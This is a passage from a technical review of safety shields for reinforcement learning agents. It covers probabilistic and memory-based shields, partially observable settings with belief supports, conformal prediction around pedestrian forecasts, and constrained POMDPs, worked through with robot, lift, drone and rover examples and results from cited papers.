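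They then tested a real robot dog on a course three metres long and one metre wide, which crossed a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot consistently strayed out of bounds without a safety filter, and also with a filter that ignored the disturbances. With a filter calibrated on 5,000 recorded steps, it stayed within bounds in four runs out of five. Modelling the noise clearly helped, but five runs are too few to estimate the risk precisely. The results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%.

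## Enforcing a limit on risk one action at a time

Some of the actions a learning agent tries may break the safety rule, and its policy keeps changing as it learns. One way to make the agent obey the rule is to put a shield between it and the world. The shield uses a model of the world to check each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that would break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Either design works with almost any learning algorithm.

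### Why a local check is enough for an absolute rule

Under an absolute rule, the designer first finds the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding harm. Working backward, the designer marks all unsafe states, then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until no more states qualify. Every unmarked state then has at least one action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state. The shield permits only these actions.

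Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, and the controller must keep it open for three seconds after opening it. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres before the controller can close it. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though an overflow is still seconds away.

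An agent that starts in an unmarked state and takes only permitted actions stays in unmarked states, so it never reaches an unsafe one. The shield also never blocks an action chosen by a policy that obeys the absolute rule. A blocked action might lead to a marked state, where every course of action carries some risk of harm, so a policy that would take one breaks the rule.

Checking one action at a time works here because a policy has zero risk only if every branch it could lead to has zero risk. The shield can therefore check the agent's current branch without information about what the agent would have done on another. But such a shield never lets the slipping robot drive past a person.

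### Risks that pass every check

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, relax the check so that the agent can take some risks. For each action a, they compute r(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Their δ-shield permits a if

δ × r(a) ≤ r(a*)

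where a* is the safest action available. Here δ is a ratio between 0 and 1, not the risk limit itself. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it also permits actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, computing risks over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a large maze with four ghosts, it won essentially none with or without the shield, because a ten-step horizon was too short for the shield to keep the ghosts from surrounding the learner.

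r(a) is calculated for an agent that behaves safely after taking a, but the shield doesn't make the agent behave that way. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example, adapted here to the delivery robot. The robot must pass three corners with at most a 0.2 risk of hitting anyone. At each of the first two corners, it can take a shortcut with a 0.1 probability of a collision or a detour with no risk. The last corner has no detour, and the risk there is 0.1.

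At the first corner, the detour leaves a minimum risk of 0.1, and the shortcut leaves 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the robot gets past safely, the risks at the second corner are the same, so the shield permits that shortcut too. In 1,000 runs, a robot that takes both shortcuts hits someone on average 100 times at the first corner, 90 at the second and 81 at the last, for a total risk of 0.271.

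Replacing the ratio with a fixed threshold of 0.2 doesn't help, because 0.19 is below 0.2 at both corners. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They still prefer to permit the second risk, though they acknowledge that the agent may then exceed the limit. They object that a shield with a memory blocks actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The objection is reasonable if the designer cares only about future danger. But a limit on the whole run also covers the 100 runs that ended at the first corner, and a shield that starts afresh at the second corner leaves them out.

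The δ-shield has the opposite fault when the safest action carries no risk. If the slipping robot can wait safely, then r(a*) = 0, and the shield forbids driving past for any δ above zero. Heck and colleagues also consider an additive version, which permits an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, this version lets the robot make every pass, as a per-step limit would.

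### The branch that did not happen

A shield that remembers earlier risks can deal with the three corners, but Heck and colleagues prove that even a complete memory isn't enough in general to make a shield both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if the agent's behaviour stays within the risk limit whatever policy the agent tries to follow. It is maximally permissive if it never changes a choice made by a policy that already respects the limit. For an absolute rule, the classical shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties. But for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield has both.

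Their proof uses a limit of 0.5 and a random event with two outcomes. Suppose that the robot rides in a lift that opens on its left or its right side, each with probability 0.5. People are standing on both sides. The robot can wait, which is perfectly safe, or drive out, which is certain to hit someone. Three possible policies matter:

| Policy | If the left door opens | If the right door opens | Risk | Within the limit? |
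|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | Drive out | Wait | 0.5 | Yes |
| Right only | Wait | Drive out | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both | Drive out | Drive out | 1 | No |

Suppose the left door opens and the robot tries to drive out. It may be following "left only" or "both", and nothing so far shows which. A maximally permissive shield must let the robot go, because "left only" respects the limit. It must also let the robot drive out on the right, because "right only" respects the limit too. But then it never stops a robot that follows "both", which hits someone in every run. A shield that blocks driving out on either side interferes with a policy that respects the limit.

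The same problem arises with a lower limit, such as 5%. If the robot takes the lift in only one run out of ten, "left only" and "right only" each have a risk of 5%, and "both" has a risk of 10%.

The robot sees which door has opened, and the shield's model contains every probability, so nothing about the world is hidden. But the shield has no information about what the policy would have done if the other door had opened. This matters only because the outcome is random. If actions had fixed results and the policy made no random choices, each starting state would lead to a single run with a risk of either 0 or 1, and any limit below 1 would amount to an absolute rule.

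Whether an action is acceptable under a risk limit therefore depends on the agent's history, as at the three corners, and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. A designer who could inspect the complete policy could calculate its risk directly. A shield must work without that information because it is meant to protect against any policy the agent may adopt.

### Filling in the missing branch

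Heck and colleagues go on to construct shields that replace the missing information with an assumption. For the optimistic shield, they assume that the agent would act as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. The shield then adds up the risk that the agent has taken on the branch that did:

incurred risk = Σ_k Pr(h_k) × [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)]

Here V_min(s) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s, and Q_min(s, d) is the lowest achievable probability after choice d in s. A choice can be a single action or a probability distribution over several actions. Pr(h_k) is the probability of the history up to step k, given the choices made along it. The shield permits a choice as long as the total stays within ν − V_min(s₀), where ν is the risk limit and s₀ is the starting state.

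At the three corners, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. In the lift, the allowance is 0.5, and driving out through either door uses all of it (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). The optimistic shield therefore permits both doors, and a robot that follows "both" always hits someone. This shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices in any single run.

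The pessimistic shield rests on the opposite assumption, that the agent would take the most dangerous actions on every other branch. The agent therefore has to choose safely before the shield permits a risky action. At the three corners, the worst possible policy has a risk of 0.271, so the robot must lower that by at least 0.071. Taking the first detour lowers it by 0.081, and the shield then permits the second shortcut. In the lift, the shield blocks driving out on both sides. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it blocks many policies that are already safe.

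Another cautious method, in *RECREG* (2026), gives each step its own share of the total risk. The shield permits an action only if a safe backup policy could then take over and keep the remaining risk below that step's share. By the union bound, the risk over the whole run stays below the sum of the shares. If the designer splits a 5% limit into four shares of 1.25%, the slipping robot can make four passes, one fewer than the limit would allow. In the lift, the robot would have to wait at both doors, because driving out carries a risk of 100%.

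A better shield for the lift would permit driving out only on the left. This keeps the risk at 0.5, and permitting any further policy would make the shield unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. A shield that permits driving out only on the right is also saturated. So is one that lets the robot drive out with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, because the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value of p, but the people at the two doors would have a preference, because p determines who bears the risk.

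Saturated shields exist for every model and every limit, but the general existence proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for finding one. Heck and colleagues therefore build approximations step by step. They begin with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's histories and choices. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice, and they add it only if that risk stays within the limit. Permitting a risky but useless choice early in the log can prevent the shield from permitting a useful one later.

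An online version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it and, if the choice passes the calculation, permits it from the next run onward. Updating the shield during a run would be faster but unsafe. In the lift example, a robot would immediately get permission to drive out whether it met the left door or the right, which would bring back the policy "both".

### What permissiveness costs

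Heck and colleagues compared eight shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a battery-powered system that serves incoming requests (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that acted at random. With three risk limits for each model, this made 36 combinations. They measured the risk of a violation and the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted. For the greedy agent in the two drone models, with a limit of 0.2, the results were:

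| Shield | Guarantees the limit? | Smaller drone model: risk; actions permitted | Larger drone model: risk; actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.240; all | 0.912; all |
| Classical | Yes | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | No | 0.240; nearly all | 0.139; 92% |
| Optimistic | No | 0.242; nearly all | 0.586; 97% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Built online | Yes | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |
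| Built from a log | Yes | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Built from a log, without memory | Yes | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% |

The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one, because the agent could avoid all risk in every model. The additive version broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the larger drone model, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than any of the safe shields, but a designer could not have relied on that.

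The optimistic shield did worst with random agents. In the corridor, with a risk limit of 0.05, the random agent fell into the pit in 73% of runs, the same as without a shield. The formula for incurred risk suggests this happens because a random agent spreads its runs over many histories, each with a small probability, so the total incurred risk on any one history stays small. The pessimistic shield kept risk within the limit but was hardly more permissive than the classical shield.

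The shields built step by step kept risk within the limit and often used most of the allowed risk. They still blocked some harmless policies, as expected from the theorem. In the battery model, the timid agent's risk without a shield was 0.063, well below the limit of 0.2, but the shield built from a log still blocked about 2% of its actions.

Shields with memory usually permitted more actions than memoryless ones. A memoryless shield permits or blocks an action according to the current state alone. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes controllers similar to memoryless shields, which offer several actions in each state and satisfy the specification whichever ones the agent picks. In the drone models with the greedy agent, ignoring history removed most of the added freedom. But in the battery model with the same agent and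 limit, the memoryless shield permitted 92% of actions and the shield with memory 91%, because an action the memoryless shield permitted in one state was permitted after every history that led there.

The permissive shields need more data, memory and computing time. Heck and colleagues built each shield from a log of a million steps, although 40,000 steps were usually enough to bring it close to its final permissiveness. In the smaller drone model, the classical shield performed about 2,700 checks a second and needed less than 2 megabytes of extra memory, while the online shield performed about 700 and needed 432 megabytes. Longer runs slow the online shield further, to about 300 checks a second for runs of 200 steps, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second.

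A larger practical obstacle is that these shields require a complete model with correct probabilities and an agent that sees the state. The classical shield needs only a model of which transitions are possible, so designers can adapt it to hidden states by checking every state in the belief support.

### Dividing the risk in advance

The agent can also supply the missing information itself. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk allowance q to the state. When the agent chooses an action a, it must also say what allowance q(s′) it will have in each possible next state s′. The shield requires that

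Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) q(s′) ≤ q

and that no q(s′) be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from s′. When the agent mixes several actions at random, the condition applies to the average over them.

In the lift, the robot starts with an allowance of 0.5. Before the door opens, it must choose allowances for the left and right sides that average at most 0.5, so it can't choose 1 for both. If it chooses 1 for the left and 0 for the right, it may drive out on the left but must wait on the right. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the history and the proposed choice, while here the robot has also committed in advance to an allowance for the outcome that doesn't occur.

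Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the state and the allowance stays within the limit. If the designer computes the minimum risks exactly, the best policy within the limit also remains available. They tested the method on several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, using risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning under safety constraints.

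The added allowance makes the learning problem larger because the agent has to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act. In most tasks the agent learned slightly more slowly than it did without a shield, and it learned much more slowly in two tasks where it had to cross a field of lava and the direct route was too risky. The designer must also know the part of the model that determines safety. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar allowance without a known model, but its bound on expected cost depends on how accurately the agent has learned to predict that cost.

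## Hidden states and rules that allow no violation

If an agent can see the state, its shield looks up the state first. A robot's shield can't do this at a blind corner, where it has only the robot's history and the belief support, the set of states that the history has not ruled out. The designer therefore has to restate "never drive into an occupied corner" as "drive on only if this could not cause a collision in any state in the support."

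This covers the next step but not later ones. Later violations remain possible even if the agent takes only actions that a shield built for an agent that sees the state would permit in every state of the support. Suppose the corridor beyond the corner is wide enough for the robot to pass a person by keeping to the other side. With probability 0.1, someone is standing there, equally often on the left and on the right. Once the robot has turned in, it can't stop or look, and it must keep left or right.

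If the robot could see the state, it could always turn in safely, because at least one side would be free and it would know which. The state-by-state check therefore permits turning in. But a robot that hasn't looked must choose a side blindly, and it hits someone with probability 0.05. Because its history is the same in every state, it must act the same way in each, and no single continuation is safe in all of them, even though each state has a safe one.

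A shield for hidden states must therefore permit an action only if the action cannot lead to an unsafe state from any state in the support. Whatever the robot observes next, its new support must also offer a way to stay safe.

### Winning beliefs and the winning region

Junges and colleagues call a policy winning from a belief if it reaches unsafe states from that belief with probability zero. If the agent also has a goal, the policy must reach it with probability one. A belief is winning if some policy is winning from it, and a winning region is a set of winning beliefs. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result from the action lies in the region.

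For the wide corridor, a designer can work out this region by hand. Let the robot have a perfect sensor that it can use at the corner, and write N for nobody there, L for a person on the left and R for a person on the right. The robot always knows whether it is still at the corner or already in the passage. In each place its support can be any non-empty subset of N, L and R, which makes seven supports per place. Adding "safely past" and "collision" gives 16 supports in all. The calculation runs backward from the collision:

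1. Mark the support {collision}.
2. In the passage, mark every support from which each action might lead to a marked one. From {L, R}, keeping left may cause a collision and so may keeping right. The same is true of {N, L, R}. The other five supports each have a safe side.
3. At the corner, turning in from {L, R} or {N, L, R} would lead to a marked support. But the robot can also wait or look, and either action leaves it in an unmarked support. This step adds no marks, so the calculation stops.

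The 13 unmarked supports form the winning region, and the shield follows from them:

| Support | Permitted at the corner | Permitted in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| {N} | Wait, look, turn in | Keep left, keep right |
| {L} or {N, L} | Wait, look, turn in | Keep right |
| {R} or {N, R} | Wait, look, turn in | Keep left |
| {L, R} or {N, L, R} | Wait, look | Nothing is safe |

The robot arrives with the support {N, L, R}, so it has to look before it turns in. This requirement follows from the rule against collisions and the layout of the corridor, although the designer never wrote it.

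The table also illustrates two general facts that Junges and colleagues prove. Any non-empty subset of a winning support is winning, because ruling out states cannot make a safe policy unsafe. The union of two winning supports, however, may not be winning. {N, L} is winning because keeping right is safe in both states, but {L, R} is losing in the passage because L and R require opposite actions.

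A robot that waits at the corner forever never breaks the rule. If the designer adds the goal of getting past, all 13 supports are still winning, because the robot can look, turn in and keep to the free side. The shield cannot force the robot to go, but Junges and colleagues prove that an agent reaches its goal with probability one if it never permanently stops trying any of the permitted actions. An agent that picks at random among them meets this condition, though the theorem gives no limit on how long it may take to reach the goal.

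### Why the exact probabilities drop out

The calculation did not use the probability that someone is in the corridor. In general, whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states to which it assigns nonzero probability.

The proof is short. Fix a policy, and let p(s) be the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state if the world starts in state s. The policy chooses its actions from the observations and actions that follow, so p(s) doesn't depend on the belief. The total risk from belief b is

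Σ_s b(s) p(s)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if p(s) = 0 for every state in the support of b, where b(s) > 0. The sum is then also zero for any other belief with the same support, so the same policy wins. The argument for reaching a goal is similar, since a weighted average of probabilities equals one only if every probability with positive weight equals one.

For a related reason, the avoidance rule depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. A sequence of events that ends in a collision has a positive probability exactly when each of its steps does, so changing the probability of a slip from 0.01 to 0.3 leaves the same sequences possible. Under a 5% risk limit, however, the weights b(s) matter, and two beliefs with the same support can fall on opposite sides of the limit.

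Under absolute rules, safe policies for different supports can always be combined into one policy that is safe from all of them, so there is a single largest winning region. Junges and colleagues note that rules with a probability threshold may have no such region. Similarly, Heck and colleagues found several saturated shields for the lift and no mathematical reason to prefer one.

The region is finite but can be enormous, and in the worst case the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues avoid listing every support. Their program uses a logic solver to find a simple policy that wins from some new support, adds that policy to the model as a single "shortcut" action, and searches again. In Obstacle, a small maze of traps with 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, it found 41 million winning supports in two seconds. It finished all 12 test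 models within 15 minutes, whereas a standard model checker finished three. The region it finds may be smaller than the largest one. A smaller region is still safe to use if every support in it has an action that is certain to stay inside, but the shield then blocks more actions than it needs to.

### A camera that can err

In the original corner example, the corridor is too narrow for the robot to pass anyone, so if it drives on, it hits whoever is there. Under a rule that allows no collisions, a robot with a perfect sensor can drive on at the nine corners out of ten where the corridor is empty, but one with the camera that is right 90% of the time can never drive on, because someone may be there even when the camera detects nobody.

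After one "clear" reading, the probability that someone is there is 0.012. It falls to 0.0014 after two and 0.00015 after three. If the camera's errors are independent, 50 "clear" readings in a row reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹. But the support never changes, so the absolute rule still forbids driving after 50 readings.

Under the theorem, the designer doesn't need to estimate probabilities, but the robot can't move for the same reason: the shield treats a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ the same as 0.012 or 0.5. The designer could remove the camera's errors from the model, and the robot would then drive after a single "clear" reading, but this accepts a risk without stating it. Setting a risk limit would at least put a number on that risk.

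### What the model must contain

Carr and colleagues combined these shields with modern reinforcement learning. They assume the designer has a partial model, which contains the states, observations and possible transitions but doesn't need correct transition probabilities or rewards. How closely the model must match the world depends on the rule.

If the rule only forbids unsafe states, the partial model must contain every transition that can happen, and it may contain extra ones. Extra transitions enlarge the supports and make the shield more cautious. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the formal definition is correct. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen. An extra transition could make a dead end look escapable, and the shield might then let the agent enter it.

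A transition missing from the model is more dangerous. Suppose the robot at the narrow corner has a perfect sensor, but with probability 0.001 someone steps into its path after it takes the reading, and the designer leaves this possibility out of the model. After a "clear" reading the support is {empty}, so the shield permits driving, and on average one drive in a thousand hits someone. Over 1,000 drives, the probability of at least one collision is 63%. The robot can't detect the omission from its history beforehand, because every observation up to the collision fits the model.

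Leaving out a possible observation has the same effect. If the model treats the 90% camera as infallible, the robot drives after every "clear" reading and hits someone about once in 82 drives. In other cases, an omission becomes apparent when the robot receives an observation that no state in the support could have produced under the model. The update then returns an empty set, and the shield has no basis for permitting any action.

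If the designer adds the rare pedestrian to the model, driving on might cause a collision from every support, and the robot never moves again. Under an absolute rule, the designer therefore has to decide which events are impossible, and data alone can't settle that. For example, a camera with a 1% error rate gets through 300 test readings without a mistake about 5% of the time. Carr and colleagues are right that a partial model requires less than a full one, since nobody has to estimate how often events happen. But the designer still has to know which events are possible, and that is harder to establish by experiment than how often they happen.

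### Knowing the support and obeying the shield

The shield needs a component, which Carr and colleagues call a state estimator, that tracks the belief support. An agent could also use this component as an extra input without the shield. Comparing the two arrangements shows whether better information alone makes an agent safe.

They tested both in six grid worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states:

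- In Obstacle, the agent doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move will carry it. It observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or neither.
- In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and fuel readings must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel.
- In Evade, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. It sees only nearby cells unless it spends a move on scanning the whole grid.
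- In Avoid, it must cross the grid past patrols that move at uncertain speeds.
- In Intercept, it has to catch a robot before that robot leaves by one of two exits.
- In Rocks, it has to test rocks, collect a valuable one and leave the dangerous ones alone.

Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five standard neural-network algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a version of SAC with a memory, and REINFORCE. The safety figures below are for REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes. They are averages over the six worlds for 5,000 episodes, each of which can contain at most one violation.

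| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of the training episodes ended in a violation. The theorem predicts the zeros in the second row, since the shields came from models that matched the simulated worlds. The zeros confirm that the software works, but they don't test how the method performs when the model is wrong.

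The state estimator alone did not make agents safe, because it tracks where the agent may be but doesn't compute what an action may lead to. In one run of Obstacle, a DQN agent received the belief support as input and could have been in either of two columns. It estimated a value of 784 for going south and 733 for going west. Going south was much better in one column but led towards a trap in the other. The agent went south twice, hit the trap and lost 1,000 points.

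Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and a list of the actions that the shield would have permitted. A shielded agent that received only the observation still did far better. An agent that receives the list must learn to follow it, and it makes mistakes while it learns.

### Learning with a shield, and without it afterwards

Shields also sped up learning in most of the worlds, because fewer episodes ended in early crashes and the agents found the rare rewards sooner. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Avoid, unshielded agents learned to hide in a corner and earned a total reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

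Even shielded agents benefited from receiving the support as an input. In Obstacle, REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn to interpret the raw observations, but it learned much faster when it also received the support.

The benefit was small in Evade. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield mostly blocked moves with a very low probability of a collision, so unshielded agents earned nearly the same average reward as shielded ones. An agent would hardly learn to avoid such moves from reward alone, which is a reason to use a shield if even a rare collision is unacceptable.

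In Refuel, the shield could lower performance. An unshielded rover often reached its goal in under 13 steps because it risked running out of fuel. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might get too far from a station, so it could need several attempts to reach the goal. The unshielded rover earned more reward in very short episodes, but the difference faded in longer ones, where the shielded rover had time to succeed.

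Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield, which a designer might want to do if it is too cautious or if entering an "unsafe" state is merely unfortunate. An agent that has always had a shield has never seen what the blocked actions do. When they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, violations became common again. They also tried removing it gradually, applying it with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero, so the agent occasionally tried a blocked action and received the penalty. This cut violations after learning from 502 to 5. The count during learning was low partly because the shield was still blocking many actions. Five violations is a large improvement on 1,023, but it no longer satisfies an absolute rule.

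### When the shield blocks everything

The six grid worlds all leave the agent with something safe to do. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tried the same kind of shield on systems with less helpful sensors. One was TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway by camera, with error rates taken from real perception data. Another was CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. They also used versions of Obstacle and Refuel with altered observations. They counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The results for 200 runs of each system were:

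| System | States | Distinct observations | Stuck | Unsafe | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Not computed | Not computed | Not computed |

In CartPole, one observation almost identifies the state, so the supports stay small and the shield works well. In TaxiNet, the camera confuses runway positions that need different steering corrections, and no support is winning. Refuel had too many supports for the program to handle. Scarbro and Mangal had removed the observations that showed a crash or an empty tank, which made the problem much harder than the version Carr and colleagues solved.

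The few unsafe runs do not refute the support theorem. Scarbro and Mangal built the shield from a single estimate of the observation probabilities but tested it with probabilities drawn from a range around that estimate. As with the missing observation, if the data never showed one state being mistaken for another, the estimate can give that mistake probability zero even though it can occur in the test.

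Some machines can safely get stuck: a delivery robot can stand still, and an aircraft on a taxiway can hand control to its pilot. But a shield that gets stuck in 91% of runs is of little use. Scarbro and Mangal's shield, which tolerates small risks, completed 53% of the TaxiNet runs safely at the setting with the lowest failure rate, but 25.5% of runs became unsafe.

### Building a shield from parts

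Even where a useful winning region exists, it may be infeasible to compute because there are too many supports. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into smaller parts, such as the four quadrants of a large grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a step into a trap on the other side. The combined shield permits an action only if the shields of all the parts permit it.

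Splitting the shield saves more time on larger problems. For an Obstacle maze with 37 states, the calculation took two seconds with the split and one second without it. With 101 states, the split cut the time from 598 to 55 seconds. With 401 states, the calculation for a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, more than a day, while the split version took 1,605 seconds.

The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in environment size, but its results table shows a smaller one. The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states. Among models with a combined shield whose size is stated, the largest has 49,235, about five times as many. A still larger version of Evade has no stated size because the program couldn't build the full model.

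Agents with combined shields had no violations. They reached their goals in 75% of runs during learning and 95% afterwards, compared with 90% and 95% for agents with a single shield and 25% and 40% for agents with none. The violation counts without a shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to the earlier averages over six environments, although the new tests covered four, so they were probably not measured again.

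Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no sequence of permitted actions reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee is as strict as a single shield's, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted action always exists. In the wide corridor, a designer could put the states with N and L in one part and those with R in the other. At the corner, the first shield permits turning in because the robot could then keep right, and the second permits it because the robot could keep left. The combined shield therefore lets the robot turn in without looking. In the passage, the two shields permit opposite sides, so they have no action in common, and the robot can't stop. The designer can avoid this by keeping states that the robot may confuse in the same part.

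### Shields around predictions

All these shields need a list of what can happen next. No useful list exists for a crowd of pedestrians, because if anyone might step anywhere, a rule that allows no violation stops the robot. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a region that should contain each pedestrian's next position 95% of the time.

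The program obtains the region by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to judge how far to trust its next prediction. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be one, two and three steps ahead. The program compares its last 30 predictions with what the pedestrians did and chooses a radius that would have covered nearly all the errors. In one example, the radius is 0.736 grid cells for one step ahead and 1.329 for two. After a miss, the program adjusts its settings towards a larger radius.

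The shield then treats these circles, plus a safety margin, as places the robot must avoid with certainty. It finds winning supports by working backward from the third step, much as in the wide corridor. For instance, a support is winning at step two if it contains no forbidden position and some action leads only to supports winning at step three. The robot repeats the calculation at every step with new predictions.

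Sheng and colleagues tested this on recorded movements of real pedestrians at three locations. The simulated robot saw the pedestrians but knew its own position only to within a block of four cells, and its moves carried it one cell or two at random. It was supposed to stay at least half a cell away from everyone. The table gives the share of time for which it did so, averaged over 100 runs, for the most crowded version of each location:

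| Recording | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield around predicted points | Shield around prediction regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

The full method met the 95% target in all nine settings tested. Planning time rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per step, but in the densest crowd the robot took almost twice as long to reach its destination.

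This guarantee is much weaker than an absolute rule because it covers the average share of time spent at a safe distance. A robot can satisfy it and still come too close to someone in every run. With 200 pedestrians, the smallest distance in a run averaged 0.25 cells, half of what the rule required. The proof also assumes that the robot's belief is almost exactly right, but the planner only approximates that belief with random samples.

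Conformal prediction can also describe the agent's uncertainty about its state. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use it to turn a camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Their shield permits an action if a shield designed for an agent that sees the state would permit it in every state in the set. This is the state-by-state check that fails in the wide corridor. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the safety they aim for is local and assumes perfect perception after the current step.

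Scarbro and Mangal later tested this shield on a simulated version of the taxiing task. When the set had to contain the true state with probability 0.995, 85.5% of runs got stuck and 12.5% became unsafe. At 0.95, no run got stuck, but 75% became unsafe. The shield uses only the current image, so it cannot use earlier images and movements to rule out states.

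## Hidden states and limits on probability or average cost

Under a rule that allows no violation, a robot whose camera can err never passes the blind corner. If its designer accepts a small risk instead, the robot can pass once the probability that someone is there is low enough. The exact probabilities then matter again, so the robot needs its full belief, not only the support. The designer also has to decide whether the limit applies once to the whole plan or again each time the robot learns something.

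Two models cover most of the research. A constrained POMDP adds a safety cost c(s, a) and a threshold ℓ to a POMDP. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) | b₀ ] ≤ ℓ

where b₀ is its belief at the start. A risk-limited POMDP, which most researchers call a chance-constrained POMDP, limits a probability instead:

Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t | b₀) ≤ δ

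If each run ends at its first violation, that violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, the two conditions are the same.

Both conditions refer only to b₀, not to later beliefs. Under an absolute rule this makes no difference, because a policy with zero risk from b₀ also has zero risk after every history that can occur. But a policy with an average risk of 5% may have no risk after most histories and a 50% risk after a few.

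### A rover that drives into the rocks

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when the limit applies only at the start. A rover has to cross a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

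By Bayes' rule, a report of rocks raises the probability that A is rocky to 0.8, and a report of clear ground lowers it to 0.2. The expected cost of entering A is therefore 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground. Each report comes half the time, so a rover that enters A whichever report it gets has an expected cost of (8 + 2)/2 = 5, which is within the limit.

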